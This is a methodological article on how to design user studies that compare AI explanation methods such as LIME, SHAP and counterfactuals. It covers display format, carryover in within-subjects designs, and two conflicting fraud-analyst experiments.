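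The effect of format also depends on the reader. The text in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* most helped people with the least experience of explanation tools. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes the same tendency, but among only seven participants. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts preferred a chart of symptoms with a written summary to SHAP's usual chart of individual words. But the new chart grouped words into symptoms, so its content differed too. To find out whether the chart or the grouping helped, a researcher would have to show the grouped values in the old kind of chart.

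### Length, time and training

Explanation methods also usually differ in length and layout. A counterfactual might mention two features where a SHAP chart shows twenty. In Hong and Roth's experiment, quoting three important sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, so a method can score higher just because it displays more. More text can also make a method do worse. Pafla and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more when it supported its answers with extracts from the passage than when they read ChatGPT's explanations, and the researchers suspect that ChatGPT's wordiness contributed. Researchers can limit every method to the same number of features or words, but then they would have to either pad a counterfactual that needs only two changes or remove most of the bars from the SHAP chart.

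Some displays reveal the system's output or its confidence. LIME's standard display includes the predicted probabilities, while a plain list of important features doesn't. A decision study can remove this difference by showing the prediction and confidence in every condition, though the explanations then have less to add. A forward simulation test has to hide both, because participants are asked to predict the output. For a SHAP chart, this means removing the total, which makes the chart harder to interpret.

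Longer explanations take longer to read, and people may make better decisions because they spend more time on the case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the explanations appeared word by word, with an average delay of about 0.06 seconds per word, so a 100-word explanation would have taken about six seconds to appear. The timer started only when the text was complete, but it started immediately for people who saw only the prediction. The recorded times therefore understate how long the explanations took. The wait may also have affected decisions, since making people wait for advice can reduce overreliance. Starting every timer when the case appears would fix the measurement. Giving everyone the same fixed time would also equalise attention to the case, but it would put explanations that take longer to read at a disadvantage.

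*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports several differences between the LIME and SHAP displays. The participants had experience in data science, and 24 used LIME while 22 used SHAP to understand a neural network that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices using five features. LIME's display gave ranges, such as a value between 0.26 and 0.36, and people who used it did better on a question that required a threshold. SHAP's display showed how a feature affected all three price classes, while LIME's showed only whether it supported the predicted one. SHAP's charts also stretched short bars to fill the space, so some participants mistook tiny contributions for large ones. A fixed scale prevents this error but can make small contributions invisible.

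Training may change which method does better. In Jalali and colleagues' study, more experienced participants scored higher than less experienced ones with SHAP but lower with LIME. The experienced LIME users often answered faster, so they may have been careless rather than confused. Researchers can train each group until it passes a test on reading its own kind of explanation, but this takes time and excludes people who fail, as 300 did on Bin Rawshan and colleagues' comprehension check. The results also may not apply to bank customers, who get no training.

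Jalali and colleagues also renamed the features F1 to F5, because participants in a trial run had relied on what they already believed about crime rates and house prices. This made it easier to test what people learned from the explanations. But it also kept participants from using knowledge that might have helped them notice a mistake, so the results provide little evidence about decisions in which people can use such knowledge.

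### Settings

LIME's explanation of an application depends on how many altered copies it makes and on its random seed, the number that determines which copies it generates. Halving the random error takes roughly four times as many copies. If all participants see explanations from a single seed, the result may be due to the particular copies that seed happened to generate.

Researchers can increase the number of copies until the explanations stop changing, as Krishna and colleagues did, but this takes more computing time. If the bank needs an explanation within a second, it may have to use fewer copies, and the experiment should test the explanations its officers will get. In that case, researchers can give different participants explanations from different seeds so that one random draw doesn't decide the result. The scores will vary more, so the experiment will need more participants.

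SHAP's baseline comes from its *background data*, a set of records that supplies values for the hidden features. For the refused loan, the background was all applicants, whose average estimate was 0.30, so the bars added up to 0.40. If the background were approved applicants with an average of 0.20, the bars would add up to 0.50. If it were other refused applicants with an average of 0.65, the bars would add up to only 0.05. The bar for missed payments could then almost disappear if most of those applicants had missed payments too. Each chart would be correct relative to its own background data.

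Researchers should therefore choose the comparison that users need and tell participants what it is. Testing a second background would show whether the result depends on this choice, but it requires another condition. Jalali and colleagues name the versions of the LIME and SHAP software they used, so others can look up the default settings. But the SHAP program they used has no default background, so researchers also need to publish the background data.

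Treating two methods identically can still favour one of them. Pafla and colleagues highlighted only the 15 highest-scoring words in each passage. People who had highlighted words themselves had chosen about 15 on average, and for one method, conservative LRP, adding more words brought little further overlap with the human highlighting. The researchers applied the same limit to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients overlapped more with the human choices when all words were included (23.7% against 21.6% for LRP), but LRP overlapped more when only 15 were. The limit may not have affected decisions, since people judged 81% of answers correctly with integrated gradients and 73% with LRP, a difference that could be due to chance.

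A fairer procedure is to tune each method by the same criterion, with equal effort, on cases that won't appear in the test. That takes longer, and the best number of words may be 10 for one method and 30 for the other. If so, the researcher has to choose between equal length and equal tuning.

### Which cases people see

The ranking of methods can also change with the cases. Jalali and colleagues first explained why the network had classed three homes as low-priced, then asked how each feature affected two new homes. The network was confident about the class of one new home but less sure about the other, a *borderline* case. The table gives the average scores, which added points for correct answers and deducted points for wrong ones.

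| New home | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction | 8.18 | 5.42 |
| Borderline prediction | 5.55 | 6.00 |
| Total | 13.73 | 11.42 |

SHAP was significantly better on the confident prediction, but total scores did not differ significantly (*p* = .12). The borderline home came second, so practice can't explain why scores with SHAP fell. However, there was only one home of each kind, so the fall could be due to something else about the second home. Showing that borderline predictions are harder to understand with SHAP would take many homes of each kind.

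The examples that people study matter as well. In the next task, participants saw explanations of three correctly classified homes and predicted the network's output for two homes it had misclassified. LIME and SHAP did not differ significantly (*p* = .58). Participants then saw additional explanations, including some of the network's mistakes, and answered questions about the same two homes again, and this time LIME did significantly better (*p* = .029). A researcher who had shown only correctly classified homes would have found no significant difference. Participants had already practised on the test homes by then, which may explain some of the improvement with both methods but does not easily explain LIME's lead.

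In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, whether the AI was right affected people's accuracy much more than the explanation did. People judged 95% of its correct answers correctly, but only 52% of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy ranged from 68% to 81% across the nine conditions, not a significant difference. People who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), as expected when half of its answers were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same trust might have helped them.

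The conditions with text explanations also used different questions from the conditions with highlighted words. People judged 80.8% of answers correctly with integrated gradients and 67.5% with ChatGPT's explanations, a gap of 13.3 points. But Pafla and colleagues also included a group without explanations for each set of questions, and these groups scored 79.2% on the highlighting questions and 72.5% on the text questions. Integrated gradients were 1.7 points above their control, and ChatGPT's explanations were 5.0 points below theirs. Comparing each method with its control halves the gap to 6.7 points. Each condition had only about 15 people, so even this remaining gap could be due to chance. Using the same questions throughout would have made the adjustment unnecessary, but the researchers had both good and mistaken human explanations for few questions.

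A good selection includes right and wrong predictions on both easy and borderline cases. Researchers should draw cases at random within each of these four groups before seeing the explanations, so that they don't pick ones that suit one method. They can then report each group separately and weight the results by how often such cases occur in practice.

If the bank's system is right 90% of the time, a random set of 20 applications contains about two errors, too few to show whether an explanation helps people catch them. Including ten errors would measure this more precisely, but participants who notice that the system is wrong half the time may become more suspicious than real officers would be. Weighting the results afterwards doesn't undo that suspicion. Withholding feedback during the test makes the error rate harder to notice, but it prevents participants from learning when to trust the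 system, which real officers might learn over months of use.

### Bare content or finished product

Putting every method in the same format, as researchers have done in work with fraud analysts, removes many of these differences, but it can also remove what makes a method useful. The applicant who was refused a loan learns from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved her if she had asked for 11,000 euros and missed one payment. If the counterfactual is reduced to a ranked list of important features, she sees only "missed payments, loan size" and no longer knows how much to change. Likewise, LIME's ranges helped people find a threshold, and plain bars would hide those ranges.

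If the bank plans to design its own screen and needs to choose which calculation to run, it should compare the methods' content in a common format. That format should have room for each method's essential information, such as the size of the change in a counterfactual. The same study design suits a scientist who wants to know whether people learn more about a model from contributions or from alternatives.

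If the bank is choosing between two finished products, it should compare them as its officers would see them, with their usual charts, wording and settings. Differences in length and layout are part of what it is buying. The bank should still test both products with the same AI system and the same applications, and give officers an equal chance to learn each one. The result will apply to the whole package, so the bank can't attribute a better result to that product's algorithm. It should also repeat the test if the supplier redesigns the screen.

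## Should each participant see one method or all of them?

Suppose the bank tests two explanation methods on 60 loan officers. It can give each officer one method (a *between-subjects design*) or both (a *within-subjects design*). Either design can be a within-system comparison, since both can use a single AI system, but they measure different things.

In a between-subjects design, an officer who sees only SHAP charts rates them against whatever she expected from an explanation. In a within-subjects design, she might have used counterfactuals an hour earlier. She would then rate the charts against those, and may notice that a chart doesn't tell her how much an applicant would have to change. Only the within-subjects design measures how people judge one method against another, so the two designs can give different results without either being wrong.

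### One lender or four

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran both designs with similar material. Participants read about fictional people whom a computer had refused, for example, a loan or the cheapest car insurance, and then read a text explanation in one of four styles. Input influence explanations were feature attributions, sensitivity explanations gave counterfactuals for one fact at a time, case-based explanations described a similar past customer, and demographic explanations gave statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

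Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5, including whether the process was fair, whether the computer had considered appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome.

In the between-subjects experiment, 325 people judged 12 cases each, in five groups of 65. Each group saw either one explanation style throughout or no explanations. Style rarely mattered, though it affected ratings of the factors (*p* = .001) and, for loans only, ratings of fairness (*p* = .046). With so many tests, the fairness result could easily be chance.

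In the within-subjects experiment, 65 participants read about someone turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. Binns and colleagues report that style this time affected answers to every question, although ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome differed only for loans. Case-based explanations were rated lowest, most consistently in comparison with sensitivity explanations. The researchers suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and focus on the details of each case, whereas seeing several styles side by side makes the differences between them obvious.

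A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another don't by themselves show that the effects differ. But the within-subjects experiment wasn't unusually sensitive. Its tests have 260 degrees of freedom for error (roughly, the number of observations treated as independent), whereas a test designed for repeated ratings by 65 people would have 192. The analysis therefore seems to have treated each person's four ratings as coming from four different people. This normally makes differences between styles harder to detect, because the gap between generous and strict raters becomes part of the noise.

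The four lenders are a bigger problem for anyone comparing explanation methods, because participants had good reason to think they were judging four systems. If a lender justifies a refusal by describing one earlier customer, participants may conclude that it decides by looking up one earlier customer, and think that unfair. In interviews Binns and colleagues held beforehand, one person objected that a similar employee's poor performance didn't mean the applicant would perform badly too. So the low ratings for case-based explanations may be ratings of the decision process participants imagined. The explanations also didn't come from a real model, and the styles differed in length.

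Binns and colleagues used four lenders because they could find no realistic situation in which one decision comes with four explanations. A bank testing two displays on its own staff can tell them that the same system is behind both, but then they have a reason to apply what they learned from one display when they use the other.

### What people carry over

*Carryover* is the effect of an earlier condition on how a participant responds in a later one. In a drug trial, doctors can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but a loan officer who has learned from LIME that missed payments matter most to the system may still know it next month. If she then predicts the system's decisions with SHAP, her score will partly reflect what she learned from LIME.

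Giving a participant new applications for each method stops her from reusing remembered answers, but she can still use what she has learned about the system. Giving her a different system each time would solve that problem, but the systems might differ in accuracy or difficulty, and holding the system fixed was meant to prevent such differences. Bilgic and Mooney could hide from their participants that three explanations concerned the same book. A simulation test can't hide the system's behaviour, because participants are supposed to learn it.

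The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which a random half of the officers use method A first and the other half use method B first. This cancels the effects of practice and tiredness as long as they are the same in both orders. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, worked out what it leaves behind. They show that the usual estimate, which pools both periods, is a weighted average of the effects in each:

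$$\hat\tau=q\,\hat\tau_1+(1-q)\,\hat\tau_2$$

Here $\hat\tau_1$ is the difference between the methods in the first period, $\hat\tau_2$ is the difference in the second and *q* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the officers' average scores on a prediction test are as follows.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 71 (after B) |
| Method B | 60 | 68 (after A) |
| A minus B | 10 | 3 |

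With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 6.5 points. But officers who have used no other method score 10 points higher with A, and that is the relevant number if the bank will give its staff only one method.

Unequal carryover can explain the other 3.5 points. If officers who joined only for the second period would also have scored 70 with A and 60 with B, then earlier use of A raised B's score by 8 points, while earlier use of B raised A's by only 1. If both had added 8, A would have scored 78 in the second period, the difference would again have been 10, and the pooled estimate would have been right. Counterbalancing therefore gives the right estimate despite carryover, as long as the average carryover is equal in both directions.

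Ho and Min need two further assumptions. The first is that the groups using A and B in the second period are still comparable, which would be false if officers who found A tiring went home early. The second is that newcomers would show the same difference between the methods in either period.

Carryover is unlikely to be equal when one method teaches people more about the system than the other. People who use the more instructive method first then score higher with the other method, so pooling tends to understate the first method's advantage. With ratings, pooling can exaggerate the difference. This happens if officers rate B lower because they have just used A, which is better, and rate A higher because they have just used B. The pooled difference is then larger than the one they would have reported if each had used only one method.

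#### When order matters but does no harm

In the example, officers who started with A scored 2 points higher with A than with B, and those who started with B scored 11 points higher with A. A study that gives everyone the methods in the same order, as one with fraud analysts did, measures only one of these differences. A gap between the two differences isn't itself evidence of bias. If A had scored 78 in the second period, the differences would have been 2 and 18, which are further apart, but their average would have been exactly 10.

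Truss and colleagues had 128 participants rate seven charts both with and without text by a language model. Half rated all the charts without the text first, and the other half rated them all with it first. The text raised ratings of understanding more among people who had started without it (*p* = .012). This would happen if people gave higher ratings the second time they saw a chart, whichever version it was.

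Truss and colleagues note that a design with two rounds can't isolate unequal carryover without further assumptions, so as a robustness check they also analysed the first round alone, when nobody had yet seen the other version. That comparison has only 64 people per group, so it is less precise than one that uses both rounds.

#### More than two methods

Four methods can be shown in 24 orders. Researchers need only four of these (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB), because across them each method appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others once. They should also rotate the cases so that the same applications don't always appear with the same method.

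*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) describes a test of four kinds of explanation on 122 people, who were divided among 16 schedules. The schedules spread the explanations across positions and situations, but did not balance every sequence in which one kind could affect the next. Even with perfect balance, where each method follows each of the others equally often, the averages will still be biased if one method affects responses to the next more than the others do.

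### Why a test for carryover doesn't settle the matter

Researchers often check whether the effect differs between the two periods, pool the data if the difference isn't significant and otherwise use only the first period. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, advise against this. They write the pooled estimate's expected value as

$$\tau+\frac{\delta}{2}$$

where τ is the effect without prior exposure and δ is the carryover gap, meaning the average carryover onto A minus the average carryover onto B. In the example, δ is 1 − 8 = −7, and 10 − 3.5 gives 6.5.

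However, δ is harder to detect than τ. Liu and Zhang illustrate this with a survey in which 453 people rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. The smallest effect detectable with 80% probability was 0.20 points for wording, using only the first answers, and 0.34 points for the carryover gap. A carryover test can therefore be non-significant even when the gap is large enough to matter.

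Using the test to choose the analysis also makes the result look more certain than it is. In calculations based on the same survey, the reported 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when the carryover gap was zero, but only 43.3% of the time when it was 0.19 points. If the analysis always pools, a larger sample makes the interval less likely to contain τ, because the interval narrows around τ + δ/2.

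Liu and Zhang recommend asking how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For a significant pooled estimate with standard error *s*, the smallest such gap is

$$|\delta|_{\min}=2\,\bigl(|\hat\tau|-1.96\,s\bigr)$$

If the 6.5-point estimate has a standard error of 1.3, carryover would have to favour A by about 7.9 points before the evidence that A is better disappeared. The bank can then ask whether carryover that large is plausible. In the example, carryover favours B, so the conclusion that A is better still holds, although the estimated size of its advantage is wrong.

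In the eight social-science papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the absolute size of the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled effect. Overturning the results would have required a gap averaging 1.17 times the pooled effect. This is reassuring about the direction of those effects, but the experiments mostly concerned political messages and question wording. People who spend half an hour learning how a system works may carry more over from one method to the next. In the example, the gap is 1.08 times the pooled effect.

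### Small order effects in explanation tasks

Direct evidence on how much order matters with explanations is limited. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed participants 40 heavily blurred photographs, each containing a face. A box marked the region that an image classifier had supposedly relied on. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

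All 359 participants in the first experiment saw the same images, with 60% of the boxes in the right place. One group saw most of the errors early, another saw most of them late, and a third saw them spread evenly. The groups were about equally accurate overall (75% or 76% overlap with the true position), and their ratings of the system's accuracy and trustworthiness hardly differed. The clearest order effect appeared on difficult images where the system's box was wrong. The participants' own boxes overlapped the wrong one by 19% on average in the group that saw most of the errors early, compared with 24% in both other groups.

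In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 images. The boxes in the first session were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, the three groups agreed with the system almost equally often (63%, 62% and 61%) and gave almost identical ratings. The order had only a slight effect on accuracy, and that effect may be noise.

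These results fit with a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found no order effect on trust across sessions. They fit less well with a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw the AI succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Pesenti and colleagues point out that participants in the 2021 study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system.

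Neither of the new experiments tested carryover between explanation methods, because only the order of right and wrong outputs varied. The researchers also told participants between the sessions that the system had been updated, which gave them a reason to discard what they had learned. In a comparison of two methods on one system, what participants learn about the system stays useful when they switch methods. Participants could also often find the face themselves, so they needed to know little about the system.

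### Few people, few cases

The main attraction of a within-subjects design is precision. Some officers are better than others, and comparing each officer with herself removes much of that variation. If *n* officers take part, half in each order, their scores have a variance of σ² and each officer's two scores have a correlation of ρ, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{first period only})=\frac{4\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{both periods})=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

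With a correlation of 0.5, using both periods cuts the variance to a quarter, so an experiment that used only the first period would need four times as many officers for the same precision. The gain in the "welfare" survey was about as large, with a standard error of 0.033 for both periods and 0.070 for the first alone.

For a small sample, this precision can be worth some bias. Suppose the bias is 3.5 points, as in the example, the correlation between an officer's two scores is 0.5, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 40 officers, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 4.7 points using the first period alone and 4.2 using both. With 200 officers, it is 2.1 using the first period alone and 3.7 using both. Above about 55 officers, the first period alone gives the smaller error.

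In both designs, answers from the same person are related. As the earlier calculation of sample sizes showed, 30 decisions by one officer provide less evidence than one decision by each of 30 officers. Researchers usually handle this with a *random intercept*, a term in the statistical model that lets each person score higher or lower overall. That isn't enough if people also differ in how much a method helps them. Truss and colleagues' main analysis of 1,782 ratings used only random intercepts. When they also let the effect of the text vary from person to person, the confidence intervals became about 60% wider. The interval for understanding would then widen from 0.27–0.43 points to roughly 0.22–0.48, which still excludes zero.

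The same concern applies to Pesenti and colleagues' results. Their statistical model allowed for differences between people in overall performance but not in how they responded to wrong boxes, so the small order effects they found may be less certain than the *p*-values suggest.

Answers about the same application are also correlated, because an application that suits SHAP tends to suit it for everyone. Suppose A's advantage over B varies between applications with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the test uses nine applications, the choice of applications alone contributes a standard error of 4 points (12/√9), whether 50 officers take part or 5,000. Using 36 applications reduces it to 2. Pesenti and colleagues' model included a random intercept for each image as well as each person. Their first experiment had about 13,000 usable responses, but its test of whether difficult images lowered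 accuracy had only 36 degrees of freedom for error, because there were 40 images.

Researchers who treat the cases as fixed can draw conclusions only about those cases. This is reasonable for Truss and colleagues' seven charts, which they chose to cover different kinds of explanation, but a bank wants conclusions that also hold for next year's applications.

### Matching the design to the question

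Refused applicants normally receive one letter from the bank and have nothing to compare it with. The bank should therefore show each participant one kind of letter when testing whether applicants will understand it or think it fair. Each officer should also see only one method in a test of how well officers learn to predict the system, because what they learn from the first method would carry over to the next. If applicants often approach several lenders, a design like Binns and colleagues' four-lender experiment comes closer to their experience, but its results would be about competing lenders rather than ways of explaining one system.

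An officer has to see both displays to say which she would rather use. The bank can ask about preference at the end of a between-subjects experiment, by showing everyone the other display after the performance test. The comparison then can't affect the scores, although officers may favour the display they already know.

A study can show each participant only one explanation method and still vary other features within participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which each participant had one of two kinds of explanation or none, but saw both correct and incorrect advice, given with high or low certainty. Showing each participant both good and bad advice makes sense because real users also get both from a system in the same session.

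In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), every participant did a task without explanations, then with one of three formats. Since all participants began the same way, unequal carryover can't distort the comparison between formats. But an improvement from the first round to the second could come from practice as well as the explanations, and separating the two would require a group that never received explanations.

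When there are too many methods for one sitting, each participant can see only some of them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts, each participant saw a SHAP summary of the whole model and, for each of two cases, two of three explanations of individual decisions, chosen at random.

A bank deciding whether to switch from method A to method B needs a different comparison. Its officers already know the system through A, so their first-period scores with B are not relevant. Ho and Min describe a design in which participants draw a method at random in each period, so some use the same one twice. The bank can then compare officers who move from A to B with those who stay with A.

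If only 20 specialists are available, having each of them use both methods may be the only way to get a usable estimate. The researchers should randomise the order, choose the main analysis before collecting data, and report how much unequal carryover it would take to change the conclusion. They should also report the first period separately. Participants were randomly assigned their first method, so this period is a between-subjects experiment that carryover can't affect. Participants shouldn't know during it that another method is coming, or they may hold back their highest rating.

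## What happened when one fraud-detection system was tested twice?

A large online retailer uses a model to score every payment from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves most payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Payments in between, where the model is least certain, go to professional analysts. Only three analysts did this work, so a study of how explanations affect them had to show every method to all three. Researchers ran such a study twice, and the second paper reports a "drastically different conclusion" from the first.

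### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts real payments from November 2019 in three stages. At first the analysts saw only the data on each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. Next they also saw the model's score. In the last stage they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. They approved or declined each payment, and the researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent.

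TreeInterpreter works only on models made of decision trees, as this one was. It follows a payment down each tree and credits the change in average output at each branch to the feature tested there. Suppose a tree gives a risk of 80 to payments with both a new card and a foreign address, and 0 to all others. If half of payments have each property, independently, the average risk is 20. When the tree checks the card first, the average rises to 40 for new cards and then to 80 for those with foreign addresses, so the card gets 20 points and the address 40. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each feature 30. If the tree checked the address first, its outputs would be the same, but TreeInterpreter's two numbers would swap. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrates this bias against features near the top of a tree.

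All three methods used the same display, which described the six features with the largest contributions in plain words, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it. The features themselves differed a good deal. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six features, LIME and SHAP 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used 34 of the 111 available features, against 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them.

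| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

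Jesus and colleagues used a significance level of 10% instead of the usual 5%, and corrected for multiple comparisons. By that standard, analysts were faster but less accurate with the score than with the data alone (*p* = .08 for accuracy). Accuracy was higher with each explanation method than with the score alone, but neither these gains nor the differences in accuracy between methods were significant. Analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME (*p* < .01) or SHAP (*p* = .091).

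After each payment shown with an explanation, the analysts rated three statements about the explanation. They rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods on "The explanation helped me decide faster", and they were in fact slowest with LIME. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the analysts disliked how repetitive LIME's explanations were.

### The second experiment

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) thought the first experiment was too unlike the analysts' job. Half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts review at work. The analysts also had to approve or decline every payment, although at work they can escalate a doubtful one to a senior colleague. Accuracy also gives a 10-dollar mistake the same weight as a 1,000-dollar one.

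The new experiment used the same retailer, model, three analysts, explanation methods and display of six features. Each condition had 500 payments that the analysts had not seen, with fraud at its true rate. The analysts could now escalate payments. The experiment also added two kinds of placebo explanation. *Random* explanations listed features picked by chance, and *irrelevant* ones listed details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address.

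To measure what mistakes cost, the researchers defined *percent dollar regret*, the share of achievable revenue that wrong decisions lose. They assumed that a legitimate customer who spends *v* dollars will later spend another 3*v*, so approving the payment is worth 4*v*. Blocking it carries a 50% risk of losing the sale and a 10% risk of losing the later purchases, for an expected loss of 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 3*v* = 0.8*v*. A missed fraud costs 3*v*, because the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. With these values,

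$$\text{PDR}=\frac{0.8\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}}v_i+3\sum_{\text{missed fraud}}v_i}{4\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}v_i}$$

If 15 of 100 payments of 100 dollars each are fraudulent, an analyst who blocks 10 legitimate payments and misses 8 frauds loses 800 + 2,400 = 3,200 dollars out of a possible 34,000, or 9.4%. Approving everything would lose 13.2%. The researchers assumed that escalated payments end in the right decision but take an extra 600 seconds. They report that their findings held when they tried other values.

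| Condition | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
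| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

No explanation method significantly changed accuracy, revenue lost or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment (*p* = .01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 (*p* = .03). Random explanations did about as well as the real ones.

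The times in the table include a 600-second penalty for each escalation, so each percentage point of escalations adds 6 seconds to the average. Analysts were 28 seconds faster with the score than with the data alone, and roughly 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. Without the penalty, they spent about 38 seconds on a payment with the score, 48 with SHAP and 49 with random explanations. The 11-second gap between SHAP and random explanations in the table therefore comes from escalations, and analysts apparently spent as long on meaningless lists of features as on SHAP's.

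### How uncertain the differences are

For two conditions with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n*₁ and *n*₂ payments, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Revenue lost depends on the size of each payment, so this formula doesn't apply to it. Martin, Chen and colleagues published 90% intervals for each condition in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), and one can use these to estimate intervals for the differences. They recalculated the loss with the score alone as 9.2% instead of 8.9%, and the last column uses their figure. All differences are in percentage points.

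| Comparison | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP minus LIME | +1.1 (−6.7 to 9.0) | −1.3 (−6.0 to 3.4) | −1.9 (−6.0 to 2.2) |
| SHAP minus TreeInterpreter | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.1) | +1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) | −0.3 (−3.5 to 2.9) |
| LIME minus TreeInterpreter | +2.1 (−5.8 to 10.0) | +2.3 (−2.5 to 7.1) | +1.6 (−2.5 to 5.7) |
| SHAP minus score alone | +8.7 (−0.2 to 17.6) | −0.3 (−5.1 to 4.5) | +0.5 (−3.0 to 4.0) |

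Neither experiment can rank the methods. Jesus and colleagues had planned to detect differences of 15 points, and detecting a true difference of 3.2 points would take about 3,700 payments per condition. The second experiment was more precise, but its data are compatible with SHAP reducing the revenue lost from 9.2% to 6.2%. A retailer would care about cutting its losses by a third, so the lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none.

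LIME's loss of 11.6% is hard to compare with the other losses because each condition had its own payments, and LIME's seem to have been unusually costly. Martin and colleagues calculated that, without any analysts, the fraud model would have lost 16.4% of revenue on LIME's payments, 10.9% on SHAP's and 10.2% on TreeInterpreter's. With LIME, the analysts lost 4.8 percentage points less than the model alone, compared with 1.2 points less with SHAP and 0.2 points less with TreeInterpreter. By this comparison LIME comes first instead of last. That ranking isn't trustworthy either, because the model's figures are too imprecise (the 90% interval for LIME's payments runs from 9.9% to 22.6%).

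### Why the results diverged

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study attributed a significant increase in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment established that any method helped. Still, accuracy in the first experiment was 5 to 9 points higher with each of the three methods than with the score alone, and this lead disappeared in the second.

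The fraud rate is an obvious suspect, because accuracy depends on it. If π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{frauds caught}+(1-\pi)\times\text{legitimate payments approved}$$

These analysts approved most payments, so they automatically looked more accurate when most payments were legitimate. Setting π to 0.5 for both experiments removes this effect.

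| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 65.0% | +5 |
| Score | 52.7% | 68.7% | +16 |
| Score and LIME | 58.5% | 65.4% | +7 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.5% | 63.9% | +4 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 64.2% | +8 |

Two of the first experiment's figures differ noticeably from the published ones. Judging by the published rates, about 46% of the payments in the data-only condition and 53% in the score condition were fraudulent, although the researchers had aimed for 50% in both. This difference accounts for more than 3 of the 11 percentage points by which the score seemed to lower accuracy.

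The main difference between the experiments was how well the analysts did with the score alone. In the first, they declined 25% of the frauds and 20% of the legitimate payments, which is hardly better than declining payments at random, so the explanations looked helpful by comparison. In the second, they did better with the score alone than in any other condition, so the explanations no longer looked helpful. The 16-point rise is nearly four standard errors, so chance differences in which payments landed in each condition are unlikely to explain all of it.

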